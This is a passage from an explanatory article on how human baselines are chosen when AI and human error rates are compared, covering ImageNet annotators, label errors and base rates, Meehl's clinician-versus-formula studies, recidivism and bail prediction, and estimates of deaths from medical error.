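# Choosing the right human baseline when comparing AI and human error rates

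## What does it mean to compare an AI error rate with a human one?

Comparing an AI error rate with a human one means looking at how often a machine gets something wrong alongside how often people do. These comparisons are common for tasks that both software and people do, such as reading medical scans, driving or recognising faces, and are usually used to argue about whether the software is good enough to use. The human baseline is the measured performance of specific people on a specific test. Most problems with these comparisons arise because the baseline tends to get less attention than the machine's score.

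### The ImageNet baseline

One much-cited human baseline comes from ImageNet, a yearly contest that began in 2010. Research teams entered programs that named the contents of photographs. Each photograph had one correct label out of 1,000 categories, which ranged from cowboy boots to more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program got five guesses per photograph and counted as wrong on it only if none matched the label.

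*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares Google's GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, with people. Untrained people struggled, mostly because they did not know which of the 1,000 categories existed, so the comparison rests on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8%. On the full test set of 100,000 photographs, GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.7%. The researchers concluded that a person with enough training could still beat the program. If the better annotator and GoogLeNet had really been equally accurate, a gap as large as theirs would have arisen by chance only about one time in forty-five.

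The 5.1% then became the "human-level" figure for ImageNet, and the 12.0% was mostly forgotten. In February 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which they believed to be the first published case of a program surpassing humans on the contest. The margin was less than a fifth of a percentage point. The human figure came from 76 errors by one person, which leaves an uncertainty of about one point in either direction, so the margin was little evidence that the program was more accurate than people. He and his colleagues cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

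Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with five of its authors, who trained for about two months. This time any label that applied to a photograph counted as correct. The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best program of 2020 scored 95.5%, ahead of two of them and behind three. All five were 3 to 9 points better than the programs of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) tested two newer programs on the same 1,000 photographs. They scored 97.8% and 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best of the five people. On inanimate objects, that person was still ahead of the better program, 99.0% to 98.8%, a lead of roughly one photograph.

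### Counting errors

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. GoogLeNet's 6.8% error rate, for example, is 102 errors on 1,500 photographs. Both "error" and "opportunity" need a definition, and neither definition is obvious.

The denominator of an error rate depends on what counts as one opportunity for error. A photograph showing a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, all ImageNet categories, can count as one opportunity or three. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, drew boxes around 96,051 objects in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A strong program called EVA-02 got about 9% wrong when naming something in each photograph, and 42% wrong when naming every boxed object from a tight crop. The program and photographs were the same in both tests, but the crops also removed the background, which made the second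 task harder.

The number of errors counted depends on the reference standard, the answer treated as correct. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 5 of their 1,500 photographs (0.3%) to be wrongly labelled. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators, put the share at about 12%. They also found more than one valid label on a third of the photographs and no valid label on 3.8%. Stricter checking and different definitions explain part of the gap, but it is very large for labels that the field had relied on for over a decade. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already found that where a recent program disagreed with the original label, human raters on average preferred the program's answer.

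Errors in a benchmark's labels lower some scores more than others. When Volkov and colleagues swapped in their new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose by 5.1 points, while that of EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose by 0.05. Beyer and colleagues explain part of this difference by noting that models trained on ImageNet's labels also learn its labelling habits and get credit for reproducing them. A person who had never studied those labels would presumably also score lower on the original labels than on the new ones, as GPT-5.4 did.

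Errors also come in two kinds. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. A single accuracy figure adds them together, which can hide a great deal. Suppose two judges each examine the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the judge calls ill | 60 | 90 |
| Ill patients the judge calls healthy (misses) | 40 | 10 |
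| Healthy patients the judge calls ill (false alarms) | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy patients the judge calls healthy | 890 | 860 |
| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Two judges can each be right 95% of the time but make different kinds of errors. Judge A misses 40% of ill patients, while Judge B misses 10% but wrongly flags four times as many healthy people as Judge A does. Which judge is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which accuracy doesn't measure.

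The tie also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases tested. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the share of ill patients a judge misses and *f* for the share of healthy patients to whom the judge gives a false alarm. Then

error rate = *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Judge A has a miss rate *m* of 40% and a false-alarm rate *f* of about 1.1%; for Judge B, *m* is 10% and *f* is about 4.4%. At a base rate of 10%, they make the same number of errors, as the table shows. If both rates stay the same in a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, Judge A makes 15 errors and Judge B makes 45. In a specialist clinic where 280 in 1,000 are ill, Judge A makes 120 and Judge B makes 60. If one judge is a machine and the other a doctor, the choice of patients alone determines which has the lower error rate. Somebody who calls every patient healthy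 would make only 10 errors in the screening programme, fewer than either judge.

### The choices behind every comparison

Anyone comparing an AI error rate with a human one has to decide which people to test, which tasks and tools to give them, which scoring rule to use, which outcomes to count, and whether to measure errors before or after each later check. People often make these choices based on convenience.

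The ImageNet comparison shows how much the result depends on which people are tested. If the organisers had tested only the annotator who practised on 100 photographs, the 2014 result would have been reported as an easy win for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of human-level AI, argues that such claims leave "human" unspecified and succeed by quietly picking a favourable group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the machine. That sample suits a claim about general ability, but it would be little use in medicine, where the comparison is with specialists, who differ widely among themselves.

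The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Shankar and colleagues found ten photographs that all five of their people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, so people would have scored better on a test with fewer dog breeds. They also tested the people and the programs on a second set of photographs, collected by nearly the same procedure as the first. The people's scores changed by less than a percentage point, but the best program's score fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, below the lowest human score.

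Test conditions include details that are rarely recorded, such as how long people may look at an image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about images, varying how long each image stayed up and whether the question came before or after it. People got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat people in the first condition and 6 beat people in the second. Test conditions can also favor people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on work by Andrew Lampinen, points to studies in which the human participants get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

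Once the reference standard is fixed, the scoring rule determines which answers count as right. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so under a rule that allows five guesses per photograph, a program that can recognise a turtle but cannot tell the kinds apart can list all five and get full marks. Shankar and colleagues compared both of the ImageNet contest's usual rules with their own count of correct answers. For the typical program, the five-guess rule gave a score 7.4 points too high, and the rule allowing one guess and one valid label gave a score 8.9 points too low.

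The comparison also depends on which outcomes count, since an error rate treats all mistakes alike. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 photographs that one of their programs had apparently got wrong. In 298 cases the program was right, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear. Of the 378 real mistakes, about 41% were major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as calling a lump of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were more like confusing two breeds of large white dog. The program did better on average than the best human annotator but still made major mistakes that the annotator would not have made, so a comparison of major mistakes alone might have had a different result. In medicine or driving, one could count injuries instead of wrong answers.

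Finally, whoever makes the comparison has to decide at what stage to count errors. A mistake that a colleague corrects in time counts as a first-attempt error, but not as an error that reached the patient.

Readers can judge these choices only if they know about them, and mostly they don't. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced image-and-question tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline and 28 more gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why.

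### Three questions a comparison can serve

The right choices depend on the purpose of the comparison, which may be to find out whether the AI system is more able than people, whether it should do the job, or whether adding it makes the whole process safer.

Comparing human and AI ability requires giving both the same items, instructions, time and scoring. Even then, a test result is only indirect evidence of ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child can fail a test of understanding because the question was worded confusingly, and a language model can fail because of the prompt's format. Passing a test doesn't prove competence either.

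Whether an AI system should do a job depends less on how it compares with people under equal conditions than on the replacement baseline, which is the performance of whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work. For ImageNet, the alternatives were quick, cheap crowd workers or no labels at all. The careful annotator with the 5.1% error rate was too slow to be a realistic alternative, since labeling the full test set at about one photograph a minute would take some ten months of full-time work. In other cases the only alternative is nothing. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which looks at language software in emergencies, describes how people who need to serve speakers of other languages may turn to machine translation to provide "something rather than nothing". Even a mediocre translator can look good compared with no translation. But the replacement baseline is not always easy to beat,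 since a confidently wrong translation can leave people worse off than none. According to the paper, treating poor support for a language as good support can have dire consequences.

The safety of the whole process depends on how the machine and the people perform together, which neither error rate measures alone. On the 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the better annotator and GoogLeNet were both wrong on only 30. A referee who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would have cut the error to 2.0%, far below what either managed alone, but real referees make mistakes. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), a study of face recognition, combined each person's judgements with those of a machine and scored the pairs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average pair scored 0.962, but about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the machine alone, and the worst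 scored 0.874. When the researchers chose which people to pair with the machine, the worst pair scored 0.947.

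## What did the contest between clinicians and formulas establish?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained clinician or a statistical rule better predicts what will happen to a person when both have the same information. In most studies over the seventy years since, the rule has done as well as the clinician or better, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, doubts that social science has a more robust result. But the result applies more narrowly than people often assume, and some later studies got a different answer by changing which people they tested or what information they gave them.

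### Meehl's question

Meehl had in mind decisions such as whom to admit to law school, whether to parole a prisoner and whether to hospitalise a depressed patient. Recht explains that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, because he thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. Clinicians and rules also had to get the same data, which could include interview notes and life histories as well as test scores. Clinical judgment meant whatever informal thinking a specialist did. A mechanical rule was a step-by-step procedure that a computer could follow, and an actuarial rule was a mechanical rule that relied on how often things had happened in the past.

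Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that in a fair test, the clinician and the rule should work from the same data, the outcome has to be checkable, and the rule should be tested on new cases. A rule whose weights are chosen to fit one group of patients will also fit accidents of that group, so it will look more accurate there than anywhere else. They reported that the rule equalled or surpassed the clinicians in virtually all of nearly a hundred comparisons.

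In the oldest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man whom the Illinois parole board had released, such as age, type of offence and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the sample at 3,000 parolees and compare Burgess's count with the opinions of prison psychiatrists. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the percentages that Meehl's book gives for two of the psychiatrists. They were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, against 76% for the count, and in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, against 69%. Recht reports that the count was right in 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions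 of failure, using ten favourable facts as the cutoff. The two accounts probably use different cutoffs, and changing the cutoff changes whether the count or the psychiatrists are more accurate on each kind of prediction.

The count covered everyone, but the psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and make no prediction, which let them choose which cases they risked getting wrong. Nobody knows how often they did this.

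Other early studies gave the clinicians more information than the formula. Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Five counsellors had those two numbers plus several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Meehl reported the results as correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for women was .69 for the counsellors and .70 for the equation, and for men it was .35 and .45. Meehl called this a tie in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later counted the men's result as a significant win for the equation. The earlier verdict looks safer, because with only 73 men a gap of that size could easily be luck.

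In 1954 Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on the inclusion criteria. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception rested on inflated statistics and was really a tie. Meehl was fairly cautious about his 1954 tally. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Only five evaluated clinicians individually, so averages could have hidden an outstanding one. He also saw a problem with comparing the statistical predictions with those of the best clinician in each study, who might be only the "momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers. Finding out would take a study that followed the same clinicians over time.

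### Goldberg's rule against 29 clinicians

Meehl collected the data that best answer this worry, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg analysed them in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). The data cover 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores, and each had a hospital diagnosis of either neurosis or psychosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at the profiles and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. The hospital diagnosis was the reference standard, so the psychologists and the rule were both judged against the opinion of other clinicians who had known more about the patient.

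Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores and subtracts two others:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The letters stand for scales of the questionnaire, such as Pa for paranoia and Hy for hysteria. A total of 45 or more indicates psychosis, and a lower total indicates neurosis. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that the rule was right about 70% of the time. The psychologists averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

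Goldberg's own paper gives correlations with the diagnosis, and breaks them down by the place the patients came from:

| Sample | Patients | Average clinician | All 29 combined | Best clinician in the sample | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | .43 | .52 | .56 | .39 |
| B | 77 | .16 | .20 | .32 | .45 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .32 | .45 | .42 |
| D | 42 | .15 | .19 | .43 | .46 |
| E | 181 | .20 | .26 | .34 | .27 |
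| F | 166 | .20 | .26 | .33 | .42 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .51 | .55 | .56 |
| All patients | 861 | .28 | .35 | .39 | .44 |

Over all the patients, the psychologists ranged from .14 to .39, all below the rule's .44. In sample A, however, even the average psychologist did better than the rule, so testing that sample alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The best psychologist beat the rule in samples A, C and E, but the best psychologist was a different person from one sample to another, as one would expect if the lead came partly from luck. With 29 psychologists and 42 to 200 patients per sample, at least one psychologist usually does well by chance.

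Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings into a committee answer raised the correlation from .28 to .35, even though the psychologists never spoke to each other. The rule still did better, but a study would have reported a gap of .09 with the committee answer as its human baseline and .16 with the average psychologist.

Goldberg tried an extremely large number of formulas on these profiles, and the best of many formulas benefits partly from luck, so his rule may have had an unfair advantage. However, weights fitted to some of the patients and tested on others reached a correlation of .46, a little better than the rule, which is some reassurance.

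### What 136 studies found

William Grove and four colleagues made the largest count, using a method that Grove and Meehl describe. The team gathered every study they could find in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour. The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons, covering diagnosis, response to treatment, grades, parole, bankruptcy and much else. The human judges ranged from people with probably no more than a high-school education to medical specialists. The mechanical methods ranged from a cutoff on a single number to early artificial intelligence.

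For each study, Grove took the median difference between its human and mechanical predictions. He counted the study as a win for one side if the difference was at least 0.1 on a common scale, which corresponds to 60% accuracy against 50%. By that definition, the rules won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8 and 64 were ties. Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they ran the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

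So a tie was the most common result, or close to it. Writers in this tradition have often counted ties as wins for the formulas, arguing that formulas are cheaper. That's a reasonable argument for giving formulas the job, but it isn't evidence that they make fewer errors.

The eight studies that the clinicians won had no obvious feature in common, such as field or type of expert. Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the clinicians having more data than the formula. Clinicians had extra information in most of the 136 studies, and no study gave the formula more. This bias against the formulas makes their 64 wins more convincing and the clinicians' 8 wins less so. But the extra information often didn't help, and Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

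Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could pass on hard cases while the formula could not, which is the flaw in Burgess's parole study, and comparisons in which the two sides judged different people. They also found that years of training and experience made little or no difference to how well the clinicians did against the formula.

Grove used the median comparison from each study, so the human baseline is a typical judge. Outstanding judges would change the total only if they appeared in many of the studies. Goldberg's 29 psychologists are therefore better evidence on Meehl's question about the best clinician than Grove's 136 studies are.

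### Why simple rules do so well

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile twice may give two different ratings because of boredom, fatigue or something that happened earlier that day. This variation can't make the ratings more accurate, so removing it should improve them.

To test the idea, he built a model of each psychologist by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The models used no information about the patients' true diagnoses. On average, the models correlated .31 with the diagnosis and the psychologists .28. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person.

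Goldberg also worked out when this should happen:

model's correlation − clinician's correlation = *G* × *Rₑ* × (1 − *Rₛ*) − *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

*Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *Rₛ* is how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings. *G* is how closely the clinician's weighting agrees with the best one. *C* measures whether the clinician picks up valid patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an informative combination of scores. The part before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, and the part after it is the loss from ignoring complicated patterns.

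For the average psychologist, *G* was .68, *Rₑ* was .46, *Rₛ* was .77 and *C* was .08. Replacing the psychologist with the model gains about .07 by removing inconsistency and loses about .05 by leaving out what the psychologist saw in the profiles that the model missed, so the model comes out ahead by between .02 and .03. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancelled out most of the inconsistency, and the averaged rating (.35) was slightly better than its own model (.33).

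In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights hardly mattered. He and Bernard Corrigan put all the predictors on the same scale and decided in advance only whether each should count for or against. Then they chose the weights at random, 10,000 times per study. They also tried giving every predictor the same weight. The table shows correlations with the true outcome:

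| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

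Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges or better, and equal weights did better still. Different weightings of the same facts give very similar answers, as long as the signs are right. For example, if *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at .80. Equal weights even did better than weights fitted to data in three of the four rows. Dawes reckoned that fitting needs 15 or 20 cases for each predictor, and the two studies of grades had 90 students and 10 predictors. The fitted weights were clearly best in Goldberg's data, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors.

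Dawes concluded that people, and especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining that information. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined the biopsies, scored a number of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the doctors' scores for the individual features did predict survival when a formula combined them. It is misleading to summarize this result as "formulas beat doctors", because the formula relied entirely on the doctors' observations.

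### Objections and replies

Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University, complained from 1958 that researchers had set up the contest unfairly. Whoever built the formula could study the outcome, choose predictors related to it and adjust the weights on past cases. The clinicians often had to predict something they knew little about, from data someone else had chosen, without learning whether they had been right. Holt wanted clinicians to have the same preparation before anyone compared them with a formula. In 1970 he also suggested that prediction may be a minor part of clinical judgment compared with understanding the patient.

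Dawes replied that understanding someone should give at least some ability to predict what they will do. He also said that critics kept claiming other judges or other outcomes would have changed the result, but had failed to produce an example in 25 years. A lack of information can't explain why the clinicians did worse either, since they often had more of it than the formula.

Holt's point about preparation is harder to dismiss, since few clinicians learn how most of their predictions turn out, and experience is a poor substitute for prompt feedback. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe how Goldberg gave psychologists 300 more MMPI profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back. After some 4,000 practice judgments, none of them matched the rule's 70%. This settles the question for MMPI profiles but not for every task, and feedback matters quite a lot in predicting crime.

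Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations ignore how much harm different mistakes do, such as calling a psychotic patient neurotic or rejecting a good student. Dawes answered that an admissions office with a fixed number of places needs only a good ranking, which a correlation reflects well. For diagnosis, he said only that the critics had not named any weighting of the mistakes that would put the clinicians ahead. That answer is weaker, and a better one may be that Goldberg's rule produces a score, so a hospital that fears misses more than false alarms can lower the cutoff.

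Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, since the records of past Fridays behind it probably include no broken legs. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such exceptions, but argued that their accuracy can still be compared with the formula's. If they are good at spotting exceptions, they will be right more often than the formula over many cases.

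Clinicians usually don't improve on a formula by overruling it, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a clinician overrules it in 10 cases. The clinician helps only if the formula was wrong in more than five of those 10. Someone who picked the 10 at random would, on average, correct three mistakes and create seven, lowering the score from 70 to 66. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula, because anyone can see it and it nearly settles the question. The facts that tempt a clinician to overrule a formula, such as an odd remark in an interview, are usually much less decisive.

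Recht argues more generally that the choice of measure determines, almost by definition, which method wins. He calls this "metrical determinism." Consider 100 prisoners with identical files, of whom 70 will stay out of trouble. Predicting success for all of them gives 70 correct answers. Someone who tries to tell them apart using only the file, and predicts success for 70 and failure for 30, will get only 58 right on average. If we judge predictions by their average score, and the future resembles the past, the best method is to predict whatever usually happened to people with the same file.

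The argument is correct, but it applies only to a clinician who has only the information the rule uses. Most clinicians in Grove's studies had more, so they could in principle have done better than the rule, but mostly they didn't. Dawes's account, that people are bad at combining information, explains that failure, and Recht's does not. Recht's account is more useful for showing where the result no longer applies, such as when a patient's condition is so rare that there is no group of past cases to count.

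### When untrained people matched the tool

Ninety years after Burgess's 1928 study of parole, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid returned to the problem of predicting reoffending with a different human baseline. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several American states use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. For the human baseline, they paid 400 people on the internet, rather than judges or psychiatrists, to read short descriptions that included the defendant's age, sex and criminal record, and to say whether that person would reoffend within two years.

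Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65%. A majority vote among the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. A rule that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as the vote. Reporters understandably took the study as evidence that COMPAS was no better than random people online. The study was also evidence that the two-fact rule predicted at least as well as COMPAS.

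In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. Participants in the first experiment had been told after every answer whether they were right, but judges setting bail don't get that feedback. Without it, people did much worse than the statistical tools. The tools also did better than people on three other sets of records, and when the descriptions included more facts about each defendant.

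Feedback mattered so much partly because of the base rate. In the Broward County records, nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so a person who guessed about half happened to be close to the actual rate. Violent reoffending was much rarer, at roughly one defendant in ten, and people who got no feedback kept predicting it far too often. In some of the tests, the tools were right nearly 90% of the time and people only about 60%.

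Always answering "no" would also have been right about 90% of the time, so most of the 30-point gap reflects people not knowing how rare the outcome was, which a single line of text could have told them. Not knowing this is a real disadvantage in a courtroom where nobody provides that information, but the gap is weak evidence that the tool was better than people at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Ranking measures, which test whether the defendants who reoffended got higher scores than those who didn't, are better for that. On those measures, the tools' advantage was clearest when both the people and the tools had more information to combine.

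Neither study tested judges. They show that the human baseline can match a tool when participants get feedback and fall far below the same tool without feedback. A courtroom looks more like the version without feedback.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Studies of real judges face a problem that affects much of this literature. A judge decides whether a defendant is released or jailed before trial, and only released defendants get the chance to miss a court date or commit a crime. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that title. Researchers therefore can't simply run an algorithm on old cases and count its errors, because when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check its prediction against.

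Guessing the missing outcomes from people with similar records is risky. As in the broken-leg example, the judge may have jailed one of two defendants with identical files because of something in the courtroom. If judges use such information well, the people they jailed were more dangerous than their files suggest, and the algorithm will look better than it is.

The older studies had the same gap. Burgess examined only men whom the parole board had released. Dawes used later faculty ratings of students to compare an Oregon admissions committee with a formula, and he acknowledged that the applicants the committee had rejected had no such ratings. The committee's own ratings were also comparable for only 23 of the 111 students, so their correlation of .19 is unreliable.

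Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three colleagues partly got around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They relied on the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and that some judges were much more lenient than others.

The method starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, all of whom have known outcomes. An algorithm trained on other cases ranks them by their risk of failing to appear in court. The researchers then "jail" the riskiest on paper until the share of the caseload still free equals the share that stricter judges release. They compare how many of those still free failed to appear with how many of the defendants released by the stricter judges did. If the algorithm's group has fewer failures relative to caseload,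 the algorithm has chosen better than the stricter judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm to make bail decisions could cut crime, including failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and over half of those released failed to appear.

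The comparison with lenient judges can test what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge does, but not what happens when it frees someone whom even lenient judges jailed. The large headline figures therefore also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with the same file. The researchers checked this assumption and concluded that it would have to be very wrong for the gains to vanish. A harder question is whether judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates. New York law told them to consider only the risk of failing to appear, but a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children, and a decision made for those reasons will count as an error in a test that measures only missed court dates.

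### Does the result carry over to language models?

Meehl's question applied only to information that a clerk or a computer could process. Recht points out that computers can now process far more kinds of information. In 1986 Meehl remarked that computers could barely recognise printed characters, but large language models now process patients' full electronic records. Meehl's question therefore applies to many more decisions than it did in 1954.

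Seventy years of evidence on formulas doesn't show that language models do better than clinicians. The formulas in these studies succeeded because they gave the same answer to the same file every time, and because somebody had either fitted them to past outcomes or at least put in the right facts with the right signs. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were precisely reproducible. A language model that draws its answers partly at random can give two different answers about one patient, much like Goldberg's psychologists. Averaging several answers should help, as it did with the 29 psychologists, but it won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A general-purpose model also usually hasn't been fitted to outcomes at the hospital or court that uses it. Whether it does better than doctors needs direct testing, as in recent diagnostic comparisons.

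If Dawes is right that people are good at spotting and scoring the relevant facts and formulas are good at combining them, a language model could do some of the scoring by reading a long record and noting the features that matter. A simple formula could then combine the scores. Recht warns that such systems may erode the expertise of the people who work with them and take over decisions that call for discretion.

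The older studies also suggest that, for predictions of this kind, clinicians alone are the wrong baseline. In Goldberg's data, an equally weighted sum of the scores predicted better than 24 of the 29 psychologists. A language model could therefore do better than most of those psychologists and still do worse than the sum. Where such a formula exists or could be made quickly, it belongs in the replacement baseline along with the clinician.

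## Why is the human error rate so hard to know?

Goldberg could count his psychologists' errors because each of his 861 patients had a hospital diagnosis to check against. Doctors in ordinary practice have no such check. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to a different hospital or die at home, and the first doctor often never hears about it. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often doctors get diagnoses wrong, and their estimates vary widely. David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, has led most of the recent attempts. Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms for major vascular events*, calculated that earlier research implied between 40,000 and 10 million deaths and permanent disabilities from misdiagnosis a year in the United States. They considered the top figure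 implausible, since about half of such harms are deaths and far fewer than 5 million Americans die each year from all causes.

### Deaths from medical error, 1999 to 2016

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors in hospitals kill between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans each year. The two figures came from two large studies in which doctors read patients' files and judged whether care had injured the patient and whether the injury was avoidable. The report mentioned misdiagnosis only in passing. According to *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), the only figure for misdiagnosis at the time was a rough estimate of 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths a year.

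In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested how reliable such judgments are. Fourteen experienced doctors wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, so most deaths had several reviewers. The doctors rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, much as in earlier studies, but they often disagreed about which ones. After adjusting for this disagreement, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good mental health with the best possible care.

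Disagreement matters so much because reviewers make errors too, and preventable deaths are fairly rare. Suppose 1 death in 100 is truly preventable. A reviewer who spots 80% of the preventable deaths and wrongly calls 5% of the others preventable will report nearly 6 in 100, most of them false alarms.

In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel went much further, calling medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They averaged the death rates from four earlier studies and applied the average to about 35 million hospital admissions, which gave roughly 251,000 deaths a year. Three of the four studies were record reviews with a few dozen deaths between them. Around 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so the estimate implies that errors cause more than a third of those deaths, which is very hard to reconcile with what Hayward and Hofer found. Kaveh Shojania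 and Mary Dixon-Woods objected in 2017 that an avoidable mistake shortly before a death need not have caused it. Someone dying of cancer may get the wrong drug dose and still die of the cancer.

### From one death to 250,000

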